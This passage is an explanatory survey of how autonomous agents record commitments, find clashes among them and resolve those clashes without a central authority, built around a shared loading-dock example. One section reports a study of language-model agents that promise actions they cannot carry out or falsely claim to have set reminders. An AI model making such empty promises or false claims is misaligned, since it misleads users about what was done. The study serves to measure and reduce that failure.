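# How autonomous agents recognise and resolve conflicts between their commitments without an external governor

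## What commitments, norms and governors are

In research on multi-agent systems, a commitment is a promise by one agent to another to make something happen. The agents may be programs, people or organisations, so long as each chooses its own actions and nobody outside can fully direct it. Because agents make their promises separately, they sometimes cannot keep them all. Within a company, a manager can settle the conflict, and between citizens of one state, a court can. When software agents act for different companies, there may be nobody with the power to decide, so the agents have to notice the conflict and resolve it themselves. Research on multi-agent systems began in earnest in the 1980s, long before any agents ran on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) warns that people building agents that use language models risk repeating work on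 problems that the earlier research has already addressed.

Suppose two firms share a loading dock that unloads 20 pallets an hour. Agent R, which works for a retailer, has promised its customer 40 pallets between 9 and noon. Agent F, which works for a food company, has promised its customer 30 pallets between 10 and noon. R needs two hours and F needs an hour and a half, so either could keep its promise if it had the dock to itself. But the dock can unload only 60 pallets between 9 and noon, and the agents have promised 70, so at least 10 pallets will be late.

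The agents can still affect whose pallets those are. If R unloads from nine without a break, it finishes at eleven, and F gets only 20 of its 30 pallets in by noon. If R makes way for F at ten, F finishes at half past eleven and R has 10 pallets left on the lorry at noon. Neither agent has broken a promise to the other, because they made no promises to each other. Each owes pallets to a customer who may never have heard of the other firm.

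### The parts and the life of a commitment

The computer scientist Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Here x is the debtor, the agent that makes the promise, and y is the creditor, the agent that receives it. G is the context group, the community whose rules surround the promise, and p is the condition that the debtor has to bring about. Most promises also depend on something happening first, and Singh (2025), in *Norms and Organizations*, a set of course slides, uses the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), in which the antecedent is the condition and the consequent the outcome. If both customers had to confirm their orders, the dock example would read:

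- C(R, R's customer, order confirmed, 40 pallets unloaded between 9 and 12)
- C(F, F's customer, order confirmed, 30 pallets unloaded between 10 and 12)

The words "debtor" and "creditor" only identify who makes the promise and to whom, and need not involve money. The creditor is not always the one who benefits. In an example from Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, although the customer gets the parcel. So the customer is not entitled to excuse a delay, even though they may be the only one to suffer from it.

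R also answers to the retailer, and F to the food company. These are their principals, the parties they act for. In Singh's scheme, an agent is autonomous with respect to other agents but not its own principal, so the retailer can order R to give up the dock at ten, while F can only ask R to do so.

A debtor creates a commitment by declaring it. If F announced that R had committed to leave at ten, R would not be committed, and Singh's slides label such a message "Delusional!" Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose work brought social psychology into this field, argues that the creditor must also accept the commitment before it exists. Otherwise, he fears, an agent could "commit" to harming someone. Singh answers that a creditor can ignore an unwelcome commitment or release the debtor from it. He adds that Castelfranchi's rule leaves the period between an offer and its acceptance undefined, even though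 a merchant who has made an offer is already bound to honour it if the customer accepts. The dispute doesn't affect the dock example, because both customers have accepted.

Once created, a commitment is active. Until its condition holds, the debtor need do nothing; once it holds, the outcome is due. The commitment is satisfied when the outcome comes about, even if that happens before the condition does. It is violated if the condition has held and the outcome can no longer come about. If neither ever happens, it expires. The parties can also change or end it by what they say:

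| Operation | Who performs it | At the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The debtor | R tells its customer that it will not deliver by noon, and may face a penalty |
| Release | The creditor | F's customer no longer needs the pallets and lets F off |
| Delegate | The debtor, to a new debtor | R hands its delivery to a haulier with another dock, and may remain answerable for it |
| Assign | The creditor, to a new creditor | R's customer sells the consignment, and the buyer takes over the claim on R |

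Release and cancellation both leave the pallets undelivered, but a release comes from the side that could otherwise complain. Singh uses the term "standing" for the right to grant a release. In the 1999 paper, the context group could also release a debtor. Without such a group, the creditor has standing, as does anyone the creditor or an agreed policy names. Neither F nor R can be released by the other's customer.

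This life cycle tracks each commitment separately, so it has no state for a conflict between two of them. At nine o'clock both commitments at the dock are active, neither is violated, and either could still be met. The agents can tell that one debtor will fail by noon only if they compare the two commitments and take the dock's speed into account. If they do this at nine, they have three hours to act.

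### Norms and private intentions

A norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition that applies to an agent in stated circumstances. A rule against walking through the unloading bay applies to every driver at the dock, even one who has made no promises. Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* treats commitments as one of five types of norm, alongside authorisations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers. All five have the same form, with a subject the norm applies to, an object towards whom it is directed, an organisation in which it arises, a condition and an outcome.

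A power, which is the ability to change what binds others by saying so, is easy to confuse with an authorisation, which is permission to do something. Singh's example is a system administrator who can admit a new member by creating an account but is not permitted to do so without approval from the membership department. If she does it anyway, the account exists and works until someone revokes it. Similarly, a clerk with the password to a dock's booking system could give F the eleven o'clock slot without authorisation, and the lorries would follow the booking.

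Singh points out that a commitment always originates in something the debtor communicated, whereas a designer or legislator can impose other obligations by fiat. Only the law can impose obligations on agents that have no superior, so anything else R owes F must begin with something R communicated. For instance, the two could agree in advance that perishable loads go first. That would be a commitment about how to treat other commitments, and in the 1999 paper Singh argues that such higher-order commitments are the norms of a society.

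An intention, by contrast, exists inside one agent. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a commitment to each ticket-holder but cannot have the goal of boarding all of them. It expects some to stay away and is prepared to compensate anyone left without a seat. Singh uses this example to distinguish commitments from goals. Because each commitment to board a passenger depends on that passenger turning up, the airline can keep all 120 commitments unless more than 100 passengers arrive at the gate.

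Because the definition leaves out intentions, an observer can tell that an agent has violated a commitment without knowing why. If a friend promises a lift to the airport and does not appear, he has violated his commitment whether he forgot or had an emergency. Agents from different builders cannot inspect one another's internal states, so they could not use a test that relied on beliefs or goals.

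Commitments are therefore public in a narrow sense. Singh calls a commitment public if it involves more than one agent, even if the two parties never disclose it to a third. So R's promise to its customer is public even if F knows nothing about it.

### What a governor supplies

A governor is an authority outside the agents that can see their commitments, decide between them and enforce the decision without the agents' consent. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents software that comes close to one. The software runs electronic institutions, which *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) describes as a computational analogue of the institutions that coordinate people. An institution's designers specify who may say what to whom, at which point and with what consequences. AMELI then applies the specification to whichever agents join, and does not require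 them to be honest or competent.

Esteva and colleagues give each participating agent its own program, called a governor, and the agent can communicate only with that program. The governors are part of a larger authority that also includes several kinds of manager. When an agent sends a message, its governor forwards it to the scene manager, the program in charge of that activity. The scene manager checks the message against the rules and what the participants have said so far. If the message is valid, it goes to the addressees' governors, which pass it to their agents, and the scene manager updates the record. Otherwise, it is blocked, and the sender's governor reports the failure. In an auction that Esteva and colleagues ran, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid 18 euros for zero units. The scene manager rejected the bid because it broke a constraint in the specification.

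The system has all three functions of a governor in some form. An institution manager provides the full view by keeping information about every participant and every activity under way. The scene managers have the authority to rule on messages. Enforcement comes from the message path, which is an agent's only way to reach the others. Each governor also keeps a list of its agent's obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, one rule adds the obligation to pay, and another removes it once the buyer has paid.

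If every booking at the dock went through such a system, the designers could add a constraint that no booking may exceed the hours left. R books two hours. F then asks for an hour and a half when only one hour remains, and the scene manager refuses. F learns this before it has promised anything, provided it books first. But in choosing this constraint, the designers have favoured whoever asks first. The rules for obligations that Esteva and colleagues describe add and remove debts but do not compare them. A governor that had to choose between R and F after both had promised would need a further rule.

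In *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions*, Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu encountered a limit to AMELI's enforcement. The platform can block a message, but it cannot force an agent to act, move it from one activity to another or shut it down, so an activity that needs an absent or stalled agent has to wait. They added an agent that invites available agents to take part and creates new ones when too few accept. At the dock, a message filter could refuse R a booking after ten o'clock but could not make R's driver pull out of the bay.

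### Self-governance

Singh starts from a setting in which nobody could have installed a governor of this kind. The Ocean Observatories Initiative was a thirty-year, $400 million project through which laboratories, universities and schools would share underwater vehicles, buoys and data, most of which the project would not own. The participants were peers without authority over one another. Singh says they arranged their dealings "by phone call", which he expected to break down once there were thousands of participants and decisions had to be made at the speed of software. He defines governance as autonomous parties administering themselves, in contrast to management, in which superiors direct subordinates.

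In his design, each party's agent stores the norms that involve its principal, with no central record. The agent updates these norms from the messages it sends and receives, and checks each action against them before acting. It also monitors whether others comply, and may complain or give them a poor rating if they do not.

The parties change their terms by consent. In one of Singh's scenarios, two laboratories, Chesapeake and Monterey, have opened their instruments to each other's staff, and Monterey wants to bar either side from publishing joint results on its own. The ban takes effect only if both agree. If Chesapeake refuses, Monterey can end the affiliation under the existing terms.

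In another scenario, a researcher has been lending her sensor to amateur enthusiasts when an oil spill brings a rush of requests for it. She gives priority to other researchers. She can refuse the enthusiasts' new requests at once, but she has to let their current sessions finish before she withdraws the sensor. This conflict is fairly easy to resolve because she owns the sensor and is entitled to choose, whereas R and F share their dock and neither can choose for both.

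Singh's peers still have some oversight, because every norm in his model arises within what he calls an Org, an organisation that admits members, hears their complaints and may punish them. If Ryzard, a member of the Monterey laboratory, misuses an instrument that belongs to Bejan at Chesapeake, Bejan complains to Chesapeake. The complaint then goes to the body that the two laboratories formed together, and from there to Monterey, which has to deal with Ryzard or risk expulsion from that body. According to the slides, the threat of expulsion is an Org's main means of controlling its members. The context group had much the same role in the 1999 paper, as a "court of appeals" between debtor and creditor.

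An Org is still weaker than AMELI because it acts mostly after the fact, on complaints, and against members who chose to join. Singh defends this weakness with the example of an insurer that must approve any car part costing more than $500. Software could block every unapproved order, whereas a norm would let a mechanic place an urgent order without approval and answer for it later. This is why a norm, according to the slides, "Must be violable!" Somebody therefore has to notice violations and respond to them.

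Singh leaves two problems open, and the dock example falls under both. He expects the designers of a single Org to write consistent norms, but a principal may belong to several Orgs whose designers did not coordinate with each other. He also says that the procedure for arbitrating conflicts between peers is less well defined than those for forming norms and acting on them. He imagines a neutral party reasoning from what each side gains by its contract, but concedes that this is not yet tractable. R's promise belongs to the retailer's supply chain and F's to the food company's. Unless the two firms belong to some common body, there is no Org to which either could complain.

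### The questions that a missing governor leaves

Without the full view, R and F may not find out about the clash until both lorries are at the dock. Each has to record its own commitments precisely enough for a program to test whether they are compatible. Even a perfect record covers only the commitments an agent knows about, so R also needs a way to learn of F's promise, which F may prefer to keep confidential. The two parties to a single promise can also disagree about whether it is in force. Singh describes a seller, Alice, who cancels an offer of jam while the buyer's payment is on its way, so the buyer believes she owes him a delivery while she believes she owes him nothing.

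Once both agents know of the clash, they have no shared authority to resolve it. They must first settle who decides, because F would treat a ruling from anyone it does not recognise as only an opinion. Whoever decides may apply a priority rule, such as perishable goods first, or R and F may bargain over the ten late pallets. Bargaining is harder than it would have been a day earlier because both have already committed to customers. Any agreement between R and F leaves those commitments in place, so the agent that gives way must either get a release from its own customer or break its promise and accept the consequences.

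The lack of enforcement matters last, after the agents have reached a settlement, though agents that foresee it may refuse to settle at all. If R agrees to make way at ten and then goes on unloading, F can't call on anyone to make R leave the bay. The situation itself has to give R a reason to leave, such as future dealings between the firms or a deposit that R would lose by staying.

In both AMELI and Singh's Orgs, human designers or members write the norms, and the agents' task is to apply them. Agents that write their own rules can create new conflicts, including conflicts between the rules meant to settle the old ones.

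## Recording commitments and finding clashes among those an agent knows

Suppose F has told R about the 30 pallets F owes by noon. R's program now holds both agents' promises, but it will find the clash only if it has recorded them in more detail than people usually give when they promise something.

### What a record has to contain

Singh's form for a commitment gives the debtor, creditor, condition and outcome. These do not reveal the clash at the dock, because "40 pallets unloaded" does not contradict "30 pallets unloaded". A program also needs the time window, the resources each delivery uses and the scope, meaning the cases and places the promise covers.

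| Field | R's promise | F's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | R to R's customer | F to F's customer |
| Condition | Order confirmed | Order confirmed |
| Outcome | 40 pallets unloaded | 30 pallets unloaded |
| Time window | 9 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| Resources | The dock, for 2 hours | The dock, for 1.5 hours |
| Scope | This dock only | This dock only |

Without the time windows, F's delivery could wait until the afternoon, and without the resources, the two deliveries would look unrelated. The scope matters because there would be no clash if F's customer would accept the pallets at another depot.

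Each record also needs its own identifier. *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents* (Mallya, Yolum and Singh) gives the example of someone who promises twice to pay a friend $5. A single payment should not settle both promises, and cancelling one should leave the other in force. If R promised a customer 40 pallets on each of two orders, a program that merged the identical entries would plan for two hours at the dock instead of four.

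### How vague timing hides a clash

Someone who promises "I will send you the goods" has a period in mind but does not state it. Mallya and colleagues make the period explicit by attaching an interval to the outcome. They also record whether the outcome has to hold at some moment in the interval or at every moment. A promised delivery normally has to happen at some moment in the interval, whereas a network promised for business hours has to be running throughout them.

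Suppose R tells a haulier that the dock will be free on Tuesday morning, and F has booked it from ten until half past eleven. The promise clashes with F's booking if R meant the whole morning, but not if R meant some time that morning, because the haulier can then come at nine. A program that has recorded only "dock free, Tuesday morning" cannot determine which R meant.

The distinction also determines how early anyone can know whether a promise has been kept. An agent can keep a "some moment" promise as soon as the interval opens, but nobody can be sure from the promise alone that it has failed until the interval closes. Failure to keep an "every moment" promise can show immediately, while success is certain only at the end. Both deliveries at the dock are "some moment" promises, so neither would count as violated before noon.

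Some promises contain one interval inside another. In an example from Mallya and colleagues, a car rental company offers a free week in January, so the week can start at some moment in the month and the car must then be free of charge for the next seven days. Combining intervals this way can produce promises that nobody could keep. A hotel might issue a coupon that expires today for a discount that applies only during the spring break. The promise must be settled today, but nobody can confirm before the end of the break that the discount was available. Mallya and colleagues call such a commitment unresolvable and consider it as bad as a broken one. A program can detect it by comparing the dates alone.

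They also describe a customer who rents a car on a Friday from a company that is closed at weekends. The company guarantees that the car will run for at least two days and promises a replacement if it does not. If the car breaks down on Saturday, the company's only chance to replace it has already passed. Each half of the guarantee looks reasonable, and a program finds the defect only by comparing when the car might fail with when the company can respond.

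### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

An agent can promise to do something by a clear date and have no way to do it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents built on language models in *Empty Commitments*. Such an agent usually runs only when a user sends it a message, so if it answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" and has no way to schedule a reminder, nothing will happen. They call a promise empty if no sequence of steps available to the agent could fulfil it in time.

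They distinguish three reasons for this. The agent may lack the capability, as when it promises an email but has no email tool. It may not be running when the action is due. Or the promise may depend on someone the agent has no power to commit, as in "A colleague will call you back". They also include two related failures. In a false claim, the agent says it has set a reminder when it has not. In an unanchored promise, the agent has the right tool but does not use it before its turn ends.

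Tang and colleagues tested 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a message when a software build finishes. They gave the agents five different sets of tools:

- no tools
- basic tools such as a clock and a calculator
- the basic tools and a scheduler
- the basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations
- the basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff

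They ran each version with and without a short paragraph telling the agent what it could do between messages, and with the agent acting as either a general assistant or a utility company's support agent. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 responses in total.

As general assistants with no tools and no such paragraph, the four models failed in 45.9% of responses, making an empty commitment in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have done something in 8.7%. The failure rate was 14.8% with a scheduler and 28.8% with a memory. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, mainly because it usually said it could not do what the user wanted.

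These figures depend on the choice of requests. Tang and colleagues wrote templates for just over half of them, because people rarely ask chatbots to do things later. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the small models failed 26.2% of the time. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is also rough, because that model judged all the responses, including its own, and ran with different settings.

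The researchers then tried three remedies. Telling the small models what they could do between messages reduced failures to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Explicitly instructing them to use the right tool or decline cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools, but by only 4.4 points with a scheduler. With a scheduler, the models also refused 8.8 points more of the requests they could have carried out. The third remedy was a program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. This cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with a scheduler, and raised unnecessary refusals by only 0.8 points with a scheduler. But the rewriting never added a missing tool call, so the user got an honest answer but no reminder.

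Tang and colleagues checked only whether an agent had called a suitable tool, not whether the details were right, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed. A dock agent would need its details checked too, because a booking for the wrong hour does not help the customer. Checking each promise on its own also keeps empty promises from distorting the search for clashes. Without this check, if R promised a delivery that it had no lorry to make, its program would reserve two hours of dock time for pallets that would never arrive.

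### When a set of commitments clashes

Promises that pass this check may still be impossible to keep together. Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, call a set of commitments feasible at a given moment if events could still unfold so that the debtors fulfil all of them. One of their examples is a reviewer who has accepted five papers from a conference and has time to read three. The set is infeasible, even though no commitment in it contradicts another.

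A clash can be defined in the same way. Take a set of active commitments c₁, c₂, …, cₙ whose conditions have all held. Consider every course of action open to the agents, given background facts such as the speed of the dock. For each commitment c, let Sat(c) be those courses of action that bring about its outcome within its time window. The commitments clash if no course of action satisfies all of them:

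Sat(c₁) ∩ Sat(c₂) ∩ … ∩ Sat(cₙ) = ∅

If Sat(c) is empty for a single commitment, the promise is impossible in itself rather than in conflict with another. An agent may still break a promise in a set that passes the test, because it can fail to do something it was able to do.

Nobody can list every course of action, so a program needs a more efficient test. Günay and Yolum proposed one in *Constraint satisfaction as a tool for modeling and checking feasibility* (2013). In constraint satisfaction, a program represents each open choice as a variable and searches for values that meet all the stated requirements at once. At the dock the open choices are the starting times. If r is the hour at which R starts unloading and f the hour at which F starts, the requirements are:

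- R starts no earlier than 9 and finishes by 12, so r lies between 9 and 10.
- F starts no earlier than 10 and finishes by 12, so f lies between 10 and 10.5.
- Only one lorry unloads at a time, so either r + 2 ≤ f or f + 1.5 ≤ r.

If R goes first, F cannot start before 11, which is too late. If F goes first, R cannot start before 11.5, which is also too late. No values of r and f meet all three requirements, so the promises clash.

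The calculation assumes that each agent unloads in one go. Here that makes no difference, because the two jobs need three and a half hours of dock time and only three are available. But suppose R had promised to unload 30 pallets between 9 and 12, and F 30 between 10 and 11.30. Each would need an hour and a half. The promises would clash if R had to work without interruption. If R could stop and restart, it could unload for an hour before F and half an hour after, and both would finish on time. A program without information about whether R could do this might miss a clash or report one that didn't exist.

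An agent's plans may also rely on other agents' promises. In *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, Günay and Yolum note that a practical feasibility test has to include what an agent expects from others, as well as resources and time limits. Their earlier paper, *Detecting Conflicts in Commitments* (2011), gives the example of a merchant who promises a customer next-day delivery, while the merchant's carrier has promised to deliver within three to five days. Each promise is valid, but together they imply that the customer will wait too long. This holds only if the merchant has no faster way to send the goods, and the program would need that information to detect the conflict.

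### Possible and certain clashes

A clash between conditional commitments is uncertain until their conditions hold. The overbooked airline, for instance, faces only a possible clash until the 101st passenger arrives. Günay and Yolum give a smaller example, in which a car rental agent called Charlie has one car. On day 1 he promises it to Sally for days 4 to 7 if she pays by day 3. He also promises it to Linus for days 6 and 7 if Linus uses a promotional ticket by day 5. Sally pays on day 2, and Linus uses his ticket on day 4.

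Their program reports a possible clash on day 1, when Charlie makes the offers, and a definite one on day 4. A program that tracked each promise separately would find nothing wrong before day 6. The early warning is useful because on day 1 Charlie is not yet bound to hand the car to either customer.

To detect this, the program first needs to know that two people cannot rent the same car at once. It then applies one of three rules, depending on whether each outcome has to hold at some moment or at every moment:

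| First outcome | Second outcome | The promises conflict if |
|---|---|---|
| Some moment | Some moment | Both windows consist of the same single moment |
| Some moment | Every moment | The second window covers the whole of the first |
| Every moment | Every moment | The windows overlap |

The third rule applies to Sally and Linus because both were promised the car for every moment of their rentals. The first rule would cover R and F but would not detect their clash, because their windows are several hours long and the rule does not include how long each job lasts. It would also miss the merchant's problem if both deliveries were treated as "some moment" promises. Someone would have to add that the carrier's goods remain undelivered throughout the first two days, which turns the second promise into an "every moment" condition.

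### Comparing an obligation with a prohibition

Many rules apply to a range of places or cases, so their descriptions contain variables. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) presents a way to compare such rules. It represents each rule, or norm, as an obligation, permission or prohibition for an agent in a particular role. Each norm also specifies an action, constraints on the action's variables and the period in which the norm applies.

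Suppose a surveyor has to inspect every numbered position from 10 to 50 along a dock, and a safety rule forbids anyone to inspect positions 40 to 80. Both apply from nine until noon. If P stands for the position in the obligation, and X and Q for the agent and the position in the prohibition, the norms are:

- The surveyor must inspect P, where 10 ≤ P ≤ 50.
- X must not inspect Q, where 40 ≤ Q ≤ 80.

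The method then proceeds in four steps.

1. The program tries to make the two descriptions identical by substituting values for their variables, which is called unification. Replacing X with the surveyor and P with Q turns both into "the surveyor inspects Q". If one norm had been about inspecting and the other about painting, no substitution would have worked and the test would have ended there.
2. It joins the constraints, so that Q has to satisfy both 10 ≤ Q ≤ 50 and 40 ≤ Q ≤ 80.
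3. It tests whether any value satisfies them all. Position 45 does, and so does every other position from 40 to 50. If the prohibition had begun at 60, there would have been no solution and no conflict.
4. It checks whether the periods overlap, which they do.

The same steps work with more variables. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an agent that is obliged to deploy a sensor between 10 and 50 on one axis of a grid and between 5 and 45 on the other. A prohibition covers 5 to 60 on the first axis and 15 to 40 on the second, so the two norms overlap from 10 to 50 and from 15 to 40. (The paper gives the overlap's upper limit on the first axis as 60, but the obligation ends at 50.) Knowing the exact overlap makes it possible to narrow one of the norms, which is called curtailment.

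An overlap is not always a clash as defined above. The surveyor has to inspect every position from 10 to 50, so it cannot comply with both norms. But an agent that had to place only one sensor between 10 and 50 could choose position 20 without breaking either norm. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat variables as covering all values to keep the presentation simple, but acknowledge that obligations normally require just one suitable value. For such an obligation, the program should check whether the prohibition covers the entire range, since an agent can still comply if the overlap is partial.

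Overlapping time periods can cause a similar false alarm. If the safety rule began at eleven, its period would still overlap with the surveyor's, but the surveyor could inspect positions 40 to 50 first and finish before eleven. The method also reports a conflict when one norm permits what another forbids. The agent can then avoid a violation by not acting, although it might still want to know whether it is allowed to act.

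The method would not find the clash at the dock, because it compares prohibitions with obligations or permissions that apply to the same agent. R and F are different agents, and neither is subject to a prohibition. To find their clash, a program needs data showing that both deliveries use the dock and that the dock can take only one lorry at a time.

### Clashes that depend on background facts

Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018) distinguish direct from indirect conflicts in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, the short version of a literature survey. A direct conflict concerns the same agent and the same behaviour, as when one norm requires an action and another forbids it. In an indirect conflict, the norms describe different but related things. They count two obligations as an indirect conflict if one agent cannot perform both actions at the same time.

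Vasconcelos and colleagues use what they call domain axioms, which state what an action involves, to find some indirect conflicts. If one norm permits an agent to move from one place to another and a second forbids it to fly there, unification fails because the two actions have different names. If flying is the only way to get there, an axiom can state that moving counts as flying. The program then replaces "move" with "fly" and finds the conflict.

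In a longer example, aid workers are stranded and the weather is bad. One rule obliges the commander of a rescue team to evacuate them, and another forbids helicopters to fly. An axiom breaks the evacuation down into gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting the workers out. The program gives the commander an obligation for each step and compares each obligation with the existing norms. The obligation to fly conflicts with the ban. If a step has substeps, the program repeats the procedure for them.

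The team could ask a partner with helicopters elsewhere to fly instead. But the partner would need intelligence about the area, which another rule forbids the team to share. The program finds this second conflict once the team adds a permission to share information about that area.

Delegation can have similar effects, because it moves an obligation to an agent with different restrictions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also give rules for delegation, and in one of their examples a lieutenant's duty to reconnoitre an area becomes a sergeant's duty to gather intelligence there. If R passed its delivery to a haulier, R's program would have to compare the delivery with the haulier's commitments, which the haulier might not disclose.

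The facts can be hard to state correctly. In Günay and Yolum's conference example, one commitment requires an agent to assign reviewers to papers, and another forbids it to see the authors' names. The conflict can be detected only if somebody has recorded that assigning reviewers involves looking at the names. Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that compiling such facts for a real setting is not trivial. Their definition also breaks down prohibitions in the same way as obligations. Taken literally, it would turn a ban on evacuating an area into a ban on gathering intelligence there, which whoever issued the ban may never have intended.

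### Clashes among three or more commitments

Suppose R has promised three customers 24 pallets each between nine and noon, and F is not using the dock that day. Each job takes 1.2 hours. Any two jobs take 2.4 hours and fit into the three-hour window, but all three would take 3.6 hours. A program that compared the promises only in pairs would miss the clash.

Many methods look for conflicts only between pairs of norms or commitments. Vasconcelos and colleagues define a conflict as a relation between two norms, and Günay and Yolum left conflicts among more than two commitments to future work. Santos and colleagues describe a normative conflict as one in which fulfilling one norm causes the violation of another. This definition does not cover R's three jobs, because R has time for any two of them but not all three.

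Testing the whole set at once avoids the problem. If R's program searches for a timetable that includes all three jobs, it finds none and reports a clash. One test is also enough to show whether an agent can keep all of 20 commitments, although it may take a long time if there are many possible timetables.

But R cannot tell from this result which commitments are responsible. Twenty commitments form 190 pairs, which are easy to check. If no pair clashes, the program can check the 1,140 groups of three, then larger groups. Twenty commitments have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets, and each additional commitment doubles that number.

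The program can narrow the search more quickly by removing one commitment at a time and testing the rest. If the rest still clash, it leaves that commitment out. Otherwise, it puts the commitment back. After trying each of the 20 commitments once, it has a group that clashes but would stop clashing if any one member were removed. This takes 20 tests rather than a million.

The group may not be the smallest one that clashes, however. Suppose five jobs taking 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2 hours have to fit into a three-hour morning. The first two clash on their own. If the program first removes the two-hour job, the others still clash, so it leaves that job out. It then leaves out the 1.5-hour job for the same reason and ends with the three shorter jobs. These do clash, but the program has missed the smaller clash between the first two. To guarantee finding the smallest group, it may have to check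 subsets in order of size.

The difference affects whom R needs to talk to. If two jobs clash, R knows that at least one of two customers will be affected. Resolving one clash may still leave another, because the three shorter jobs would not fit even if R dropped both longer ones.

### Misses and false alarms

Santos and colleagues found several families of detection methods. Some rewrite norms in a common form so that a program can compare them, and others use unification and constraint tests like those above. Some draw on an ontology, a structured description of the entities and actions in a field and how they relate. Others check an agent's plans, and still others model every sequence of events that would satisfy a contract. They conclude that no single method is best. The choice depends on which kinds of norm the system has to express, which relationships the method can capture and how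 much computing time it takes.

Designers can check for conflicts before any agent runs, but they will not know everything that will happen later. Belchior, Santos and Silva discuss conflicts that depend on the order of events. Suppose a dock requires two hours of cleaning between chemicals and food. If R is delivering chemicals and F food, the rule delays F only when R's lorry arrives first. Belchior and colleagues describe two ways to anticipate such cases. The designer can give a program examples of how events might unfold and have it check them, or the program can look for potential conflicts and generate the examples itself.

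Even a correct test gives wrong answers if the records are wrong. Language-model agents make many of their promises in ordinary sentences, so a program has to find the promises before it can compare them. Tang and colleagues measured how well their program did this by comparing its results with 400 human labels. The labellers agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.94 on the overall outcome of a response, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

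The program detected 92% of the failures that the human labellers found, but the labellers agreed with only 69% of the failures it marked. Its most common mistake was to treat a polite refusal or a request for more information as an empty promise. Half of the sample came from responses in which the program had already found a commitment or a false claim, so the share of false alarms could differ in ordinary use. If Tang and colleagues count all such disagreements in the models' favour, and add nothing for the failures the program missed, the small models' failure rate without tools falls from 45.9% to at least 31.5%.

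The program was less complete at the earlier step of finding commitments. When it reported one, a human labeller agreed 94% of the time, but it found none in about three in ten of the responses in which people did. If R's program collected promises from R's messages with the same accuracy, it would fail to record many of them and could not detect clashes involving them. R could avoid much of this loss by recording each promise, with its window and resources, when making it, instead of trying to recover this information from the conversation later.

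The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If R's program wrongly reports a clash with F at nine o'clock, R may spend a few minutes asking F about its plans. If the program misses a real clash, R may learn of it only when F's lorry arrives at ten, while R still has 20 of its own pallets to unload.

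## Finding clashes when no agent sees every commitment

At nine o'clock, R has information only about its own 40 pallets, and F only about its own 30. Each agent's timetable works because it leaves out the other's lorry. A program needs both promises to test them together, and nobody at the dock has both.

The agents could send each other lists of all their promises, but R may not know that F uses the dock, so it would have to write to every firm that might. Ten firms make 45 pairs, and each pair would have to exchange lists again whenever either side made a new promise. F also has good reason to refuse, since a full list would show a possible rival who its customers are, how much they buy and when. Researchers have found several ways to detect clashes while disclosing less, though each misses some.

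### Announcing a plan before acting

In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose a protocol, or set of rules for exchanging messages, for agents that answer to different principals. Many language-model agents already use tools through the Model Context Protocol and delegate tasks to one another through Agent2Agent. According to Qian and colleagues, both protocols assume that a single principal owns and trusts all the agents.

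Under MPAC, agents join a session run by a coordinator, a program that receives their messages and puts every change to anything shared into a single order. Before an agent acts, it announces an intent. The announcement gives the agent's objective, its priority, how long the intent remains valid and its scope, meaning the resources it will touch. The existing software describes a scope as a set of files or a set of tasks. One demonstration treats the days of a holiday as tasks, and half-hour slots at a dock could work in the same way. A clash between R and F would then go through these steps:

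1. R announces that it will use the dock from nine to eleven, and F that it will use it from ten to half past eleven.
2. The coordinator finds that both scopes include the slots from ten to eleven. It issues a conflict report with an identifier, a category, a severity and the agents involved. The categories include overlapping scopes, contradictory goals and competition for a resource.
3. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can give its reasons in ordinary language.
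4. If someone entitled to resolve the conflict under the session's rules does so, the coordinator records the resolution and the agents carry on.
5. If no resolution arrives within a set time, the coordinator freezes the slots from ten to eleven. It then rejects any change to them and any new intent that lies wholly inside them. It accepts an intent that only partly overlaps them, with a warning.

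The freeze applies to the resource itself, so an agent cannot avoid it by omitting the reference to its intent from a message. At the dock, a freeze until noon would leave both sides worse off. R could unload only from nine to ten and F only from eleven to noon, so the dock would handle 40 pallets that morning instead of 60.

F has to reveal when it wants the dock and for what purpose, but not its customer's name or what it owes. In the next version, Qian and colleagues plan to let agents subscribe to messages about particular scopes instead of receiving every message.

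However, the coordinator compares plans, and a plan can change while the promise stays the same. If R owed only 20 pallets and had announced that it would unload them between ten and eleven, it would receive the same conflict report, although it could move to nine. The coordinator looks for resources that appear in both scopes and does not calculate whether both jobs would fit into the morning. To find out whether they really clash, R and F still have to tell each other how long their jobs will take and when they must be finished. But they know whom to ask, and firms whose plans never overlap don't have to disclose anything to each other.

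The method misses whatever the agents leave out of their scopes. Qian and colleagues give the example of a change to one function that will eventually affect every part of a program that uses it. If an agent lists only the file it means to edit, the coordinator cannot foresee these effects. The protocol requires announcements only in sessions that use the stricter of its two sets of rules, and recommends them in the rest. It also cannot detect agents outside the session.

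If R and F announce their plans on the morning of the delivery, they learn of the clash after both have promised their customers. To prevent the clash, they would have to announce their intended promises before making them.

### What the MPAC demonstrations found

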